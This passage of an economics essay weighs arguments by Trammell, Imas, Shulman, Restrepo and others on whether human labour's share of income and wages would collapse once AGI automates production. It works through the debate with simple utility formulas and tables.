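Human work comes to dominate spending in Trammell's illustration because it is the only scarce thing there. But machines also can't make more natural beaches or historical artefacts, or clear more flight paths for private jets, and patents keep some other goods scarce. Spending could shift to any of these instead. Trammell compares them with "human-intrinsic" goods, such as concerts by human performers, which include human work by definition. In the United States, mining is 1.2% of GDP. Arts, entertainment and recreation together are 1.1%, and wages in that sector are under 0.6%, so human performers don't start with a larger share of the economy than minerals.

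Imas accepts in a footnote to his essay that land, energy and computing power may take a large share of income. This is consistent with his argument, which requires only that human work be one of several scarce things that people spend heavily on. But if other things are scarce too, scarcity alone gives no reason to expect human work's share to be large.

Some goods keep their value because people use them to compete. If two countries both double their number of military drones, neither is any safer, and each still wants more than the other. In Trammell's central case, doubling the supply halves the price, so drones keep the same share of spending. That would stop the labour share from approaching 100% without pushing it to zero. But if the bigger army almost always won, each extra drone would be worth as much as the last, and military spending could crowd out everything else. Lawsuits might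 work the other way, because once both sides have spent enough, the evidence decides the case and more legal work is useless.

### People who always want more machines

Philanthropy could also absorb unlimited amounts of machine output. Suppose someone wants as many happy beings as possible to exist, and machines can create happy artificial minds. In the formula from the previous section, let each unit of machine output she spends this way always give her 0.5 units of satisfaction, so an extra unit is never worth less than that to her. If everyone felt as she does, 10 units of machine output and one of human work would give a labour share of 7%, compared with 99% before. With 100 units of machine output, it would be 0.7%.

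Most people don't feel this way, but Trammell argues that a few who do might be enough. Someone who always has a use for more machines will save more than someone who has everything they want, so she will eventually own most of the wealth, and what she buys will determine the labour share.

Shulman thinks the desire for status, which Imas relies on, could also reduce labour's share of income. Rich people compete by owning sports teams and rocket companies as well as by hiring staff, and some want to be the richest. Today their investments pay wages because people build the data centres and rockets. Once robots build everything, two people competing to own the most capital could in principle drive the labour share to zero.

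Imas told Patel that rich industrialists have usually wanted to be admired and ended up spending their fortunes on things like libraries. He also expects investment to pay less once people have enough of what machines make, which would encourage the rich to spend. Patel objected that investment must pay well if the economy is growing explosively. Trammell answered that the return depends on what the investor wants to buy. Suppose one robot can become 100 by next year by building others, while the price of a robot, measured in ballet tickets, falls by 99%. An investor who waits a year can have 100 times as many robots but no more ballet. People who love ballet should therefore spend now, while people who love robots should keep saving and so end up with the money.

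Imas said he had no answer if wealth became so concentrated that a few people with unusual tastes could determine human work's share of income. He also agreed that living forever would change his story, since death has broken up many fortunes. Libraries don't help his argument much either, because robots could build and run them. But Trammell's argument assumes that governments let these fortunes grow. If governments shared out the revenue from natural resources, as Shulman hopes, money would keep going to people with more ordinary tastes.

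### New goods

A more basic question is whether people would ever run out of things to want from machines. On the podcast, Trammell and Patel imagined an economist in Mongolia in 1400 trying to predict the effects of industrialisation. Most people around him produce things like horses, yogurt and yurts, and a few sing for a living. He reasons that machines will one day provide more transport, food and shelter than anyone could want, but that singing will still require people. He therefore expects people to eventually spend nearly all their money on singers.

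His reasoning is sound for the goods he knows about, but people later invented cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace, and they still spend almost nothing on singers. Trammell thinks anyone who now expects human services to account for most spending may be making the same mistake, especially since AI will be able to invent new goods.

He adds this to his formula by letting inventions raise N, the most satisfaction that machine-made goods can provide:

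u = N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

As before, K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L is the quantity of human work, which the table keeps at 1.

| Machine-made goods (K) | Most satisfaction they can provide (N) | Labour share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9% |
| 100 | 10 | 99% |
| 100 | 30 | 9% |
| 100 | 100 | 1% |

Without new inventions, a tenfold increase in machine-made goods would raise the labour share from 9% to 99%. If inventions tripled N over the same period, the share would stay at 9%, and if they raised N tenfold, it would fall to 1%. So inventions can keep human work from taking most of the income even if they don't keep pace with production.

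Trammell also doubts that being human is enough to protect workers from new competitors. Coca-Cola has a famous identity and, unlike workers as a whole, can limit its own supply. Even so, original Coke's share of American soda sales fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% today, as other companies invented new drinks.

Imas replied on his Substack that singers are the wrong comparison. He is thinking of jobs like medicine, where a machine might do the paperwork and work out the diagnosis but patients would pay more to have a doctor explain it and support them. He also rejects Trammell's comparison with medieval England, because consumers there had no mass-produced alternative to handmade goods. Rich people today have that alternative and still spend heavily on personal services. Trammell conceded that if medicine and coffee shops count as partly relational, the relational sector may have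 grown a lot over time. But he pointed out that today's rich can't buy what AI will invent.

I think Imas is right about singers, but his broader category makes the human premium harder to measure. A doctor's salary today pays mostly for medical skill, which AGI would make cheap. We would need to know how much patients would pay for the doctor's company once a machine could provide the medical care. Imas told Patel that nobody has this data. He wants surveys of what people would pay for the same service with and without a human doing each task.

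The evidence from recent history is also inconclusive. Joachim Hubmer (2018), in *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, found that richer American households spend a larger share of their budgets on goods and services that take a lot of labour to produce. Growth should therefore have raised the labour share, but official figures in *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) show that it fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. Hubmer attributes the fall to technology, which Trammell takes to mean that people kept finding new uses for machines. Imas thinks both forces are real and sees no reason why the effect of technology must outweigh that of spending patterns by enough to make wages insignificant. On the podcast he also mentioned research suggesting that the labour share hasn't fallen if the accounting rules are kept constant.

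Nobody has yet automated a whole supply chain. Trammell told Patel that about half of what Americans spend on computers and electronics still goes to labour once the suppliers are included. Computing also shows that new uses don't always keep up with supply. The number of transistors has grown at least a trillionfold, but according to Patel, the economist Chad Jones has found that computing's share of spending has fallen. AI may be reversing this, as Patel says an Nvidia H100 chip now costs more to rent than it did three years ago. If demand for computing keeps growing faster than supply, Trammell's forecast looks much more plausible.

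Imas agreed that the labour share would go to zero if machines kept producing new kinds of goods fast enough and humans didn't, but he expects new human services to appear too. Trammell replies that human abilities limit the range of such services, while superintelligent machines could make a practically unlimited range of things.

### Time

Even free human services take up the customer's time. Someone who spends an evening at a human concert can't spend it on something a machine has made, and the better the alternatives get, the more enjoyment they miss by going to the concert. Trammell expects almost everyone eventually to prefer driverless taxis, and says people with that preference wouldn't take a ride with a human driver even if it were free. Appetite and space at home are limited too. Every meal a human cooks replaces one that a machine might have cooked better, and handmade furniture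 takes up room.

His formula for this is

u = (1 − L)N(1 − e^(−K)) + L

L is the fraction of time that people spend on human-provided goods, and N is the quality of machine-made ones. An hour spent on human-provided goods is always worth 1, and an hour spent on machine-made goods is worth N(1 − e^(−K)). If K is 1, then 1 − e^(−K) is 0.632. At N = 1.5, an hour spent on machine-made goods is worth 0.95, so people are best off spending all their time on human-provided goods (L = 1). At N = 2, it is worth 1.26, so they are best off spending none (L = 0).

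People give up human services entirely when machine quality reaches about 1.58. More machines can have the same effect as better ones. At N = 1.5, raising K from 1 to 1.1 is enough. Prices don't appear in the formula because once people would rather be doing something else, human workers can't win them back even by working for free.

Real people would probably change their habits more gradually. The formula values the tenth hour with a person as much as the first, but someone might love one concert a week and be bored by ten. If we replaced the final L with 2L − L², so that the first hours were worth more than later ones, people would spend 37% of their time on human-provided goods at N = 2 and 5% at N = 3, and would give them up only when N passed about 3.2. If the first few minutes with another person were worth enough, people would never give up human-provided goods completely.

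The argument works best for entertainment, where the human performance takes up the whole evening. A waiter takes up very little of the diners' time, and patients may spend no longer hearing a diagnosis from a doctor than from a machine. Imas's doctor example avoids most of the problem by adding a person to a service that machines mostly provide. Trammell considers this possibility in a footnote and doubts that many people will care about a machine-made sweater with one human stitch. That seems right about sweaters, but a doctor at the bedside adds more to medical care than one stitch adds to a sweater.

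### Wages when the labour share falls

A small share of an enormous income can still be a good wage. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo studies an economy in which AI can do all valuable work given enough computing power, and computing power keeps growing. He finds that in the long run labour's share of income tends to zero, while wages approach the value of the computing power needed to replace the worker.

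Suppose it takes 10 units of computing power to do one person's job, and each unit can produce $10,000 a year. Employers would pay a worker no more than $100,000 a year, because a machine could do the job for that. Competition for workers would push wages up to that level, because each worker hired frees 10 units to produce $100,000 elsewhere. With 100 workers and 1,000 units, annual output is $20 million and the labour share is 50%. If computing power grows to 99,000 units, output rises to $1 billion and the labour share falls to 1%, but each worker still earns $100,000.

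Restrepo thinks people may keep working in hospitality and live performance, because the economy can grow without automating these jobs. Their wages would still be below the cost of replacing them. He assumes that enough computing power could make up for the lack of a human touch, and asks whether anyone would deny a sick child superhuman medical care because it lacked that touch. This is essentially Shulman's argument about the robot nanny. But if some customers want a person no matter what the machine can do, no amount of computing power will replace the worker, and Restrepo's limit on wages no longer applies. His result assumes that this strongest kind of human premium doesn't exist, so it doesn't refute Imas.

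Restrepo also finds that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If they were lower, a group of workers could produce more by moving to a zone without AI and working as they do now. Some workers could still be much worse off, especially those who had been paid well only because machines couldn't yet do the last remaining task in their job.

The zone also needs land and energy, which the AI economy may want. Seth Benzell makes this objection in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast discussion of the paper with Andrey Fradkin. Benzell still gives about a 70% chance that average real wages will be higher a century after AGI than today. He gives more than a 90% chance that the labour share will fall substantially, perhaps to between 5% and 20%, but less than a 10% chance that it will be practically zero by then.

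In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, Trammell shows that the answer depends partly on how closely machines can replace people, and partly on how much output grows if the numbers of people and machines both double. Output may not fully double if the amount of land and minerals stays the same. The table assumes no change in the technology that makes workers more productive.

| If people and machines double, output | Wages if machines replace people imperfectly | Wages if machines replace people perfectly |
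|---|---|---|
| Less than doubles | Unclear | Fall |
| Doubles | Rise | Unclear |
| More than doubles | Rise | Rise |

For example, let M be the amount of work machines can do and L the number of workers, fixed at 1. If output is (√M + √L)², people and machines still make each other a little more productive. Raising M from 100 to 10,000 then raises the wage from 11 to 101, while the labour share falls from 9% to 1%. If output is M + L, the wage stays at 1. If output is √(M + L), each added unit of work produces less than the last, and the same increase in machines cuts the wage by about 90%.

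Wages can also fall when machines are imperfect substitutes for people and doubling all inputs doubles output. Machines that work alone might become so productive that their owners stop making tools for human workers. In one version of Trammell's example, the wage halves each time the machines-only sector doubles its productivity. Wages would rise if the technology that helps workers improved as quickly. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) reach a result in which growth is explosive but wages stagnate in the long run.

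Trammell thinks it is reasonable to assume that doubling everything doubles output, as long as the economy isn't too different from today's. The economy Shulman describes would be very different, because he expects industry to grow until natural resources limit it, which makes falling wages for ordinary work much more likely. A human premium could still keep pay high for people whose customers wanted a human, unless those customers all found better uses for their time.

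### If a few stars earn most of it

Even if labour received 5% of income, most workers might get little of it. Trammell suggests that a few top entertainers could earn most of that 5%, while everyone else's wages shrink towards zero as a share of income. He compares the entertainers to racehorses, which people still breed although they no longer need horses for transport.

If output grew a hundredfold, the labour share fell from 60% to 5%, and stars took four-fifths of all wages, all other workers together would earn 1% of total income. But 1% of an economy 100 times as large equals today's entire output, so they would earn about two-thirds more than all workers do now, though they would own very little of the world's wealth.

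The stars' share of the remaining wages would depend on what people wanted from humans. A commenter on Trammell's Substack expects human coaches, teachers and physical therapists to stay in demand, and thinks sex workers would be too numerous to dismiss as a few exceptions. Unlike a singer, most of these workers can serve only a few people at a time, so if people mostly wanted personal attention, many more workers would share the remaining wages.
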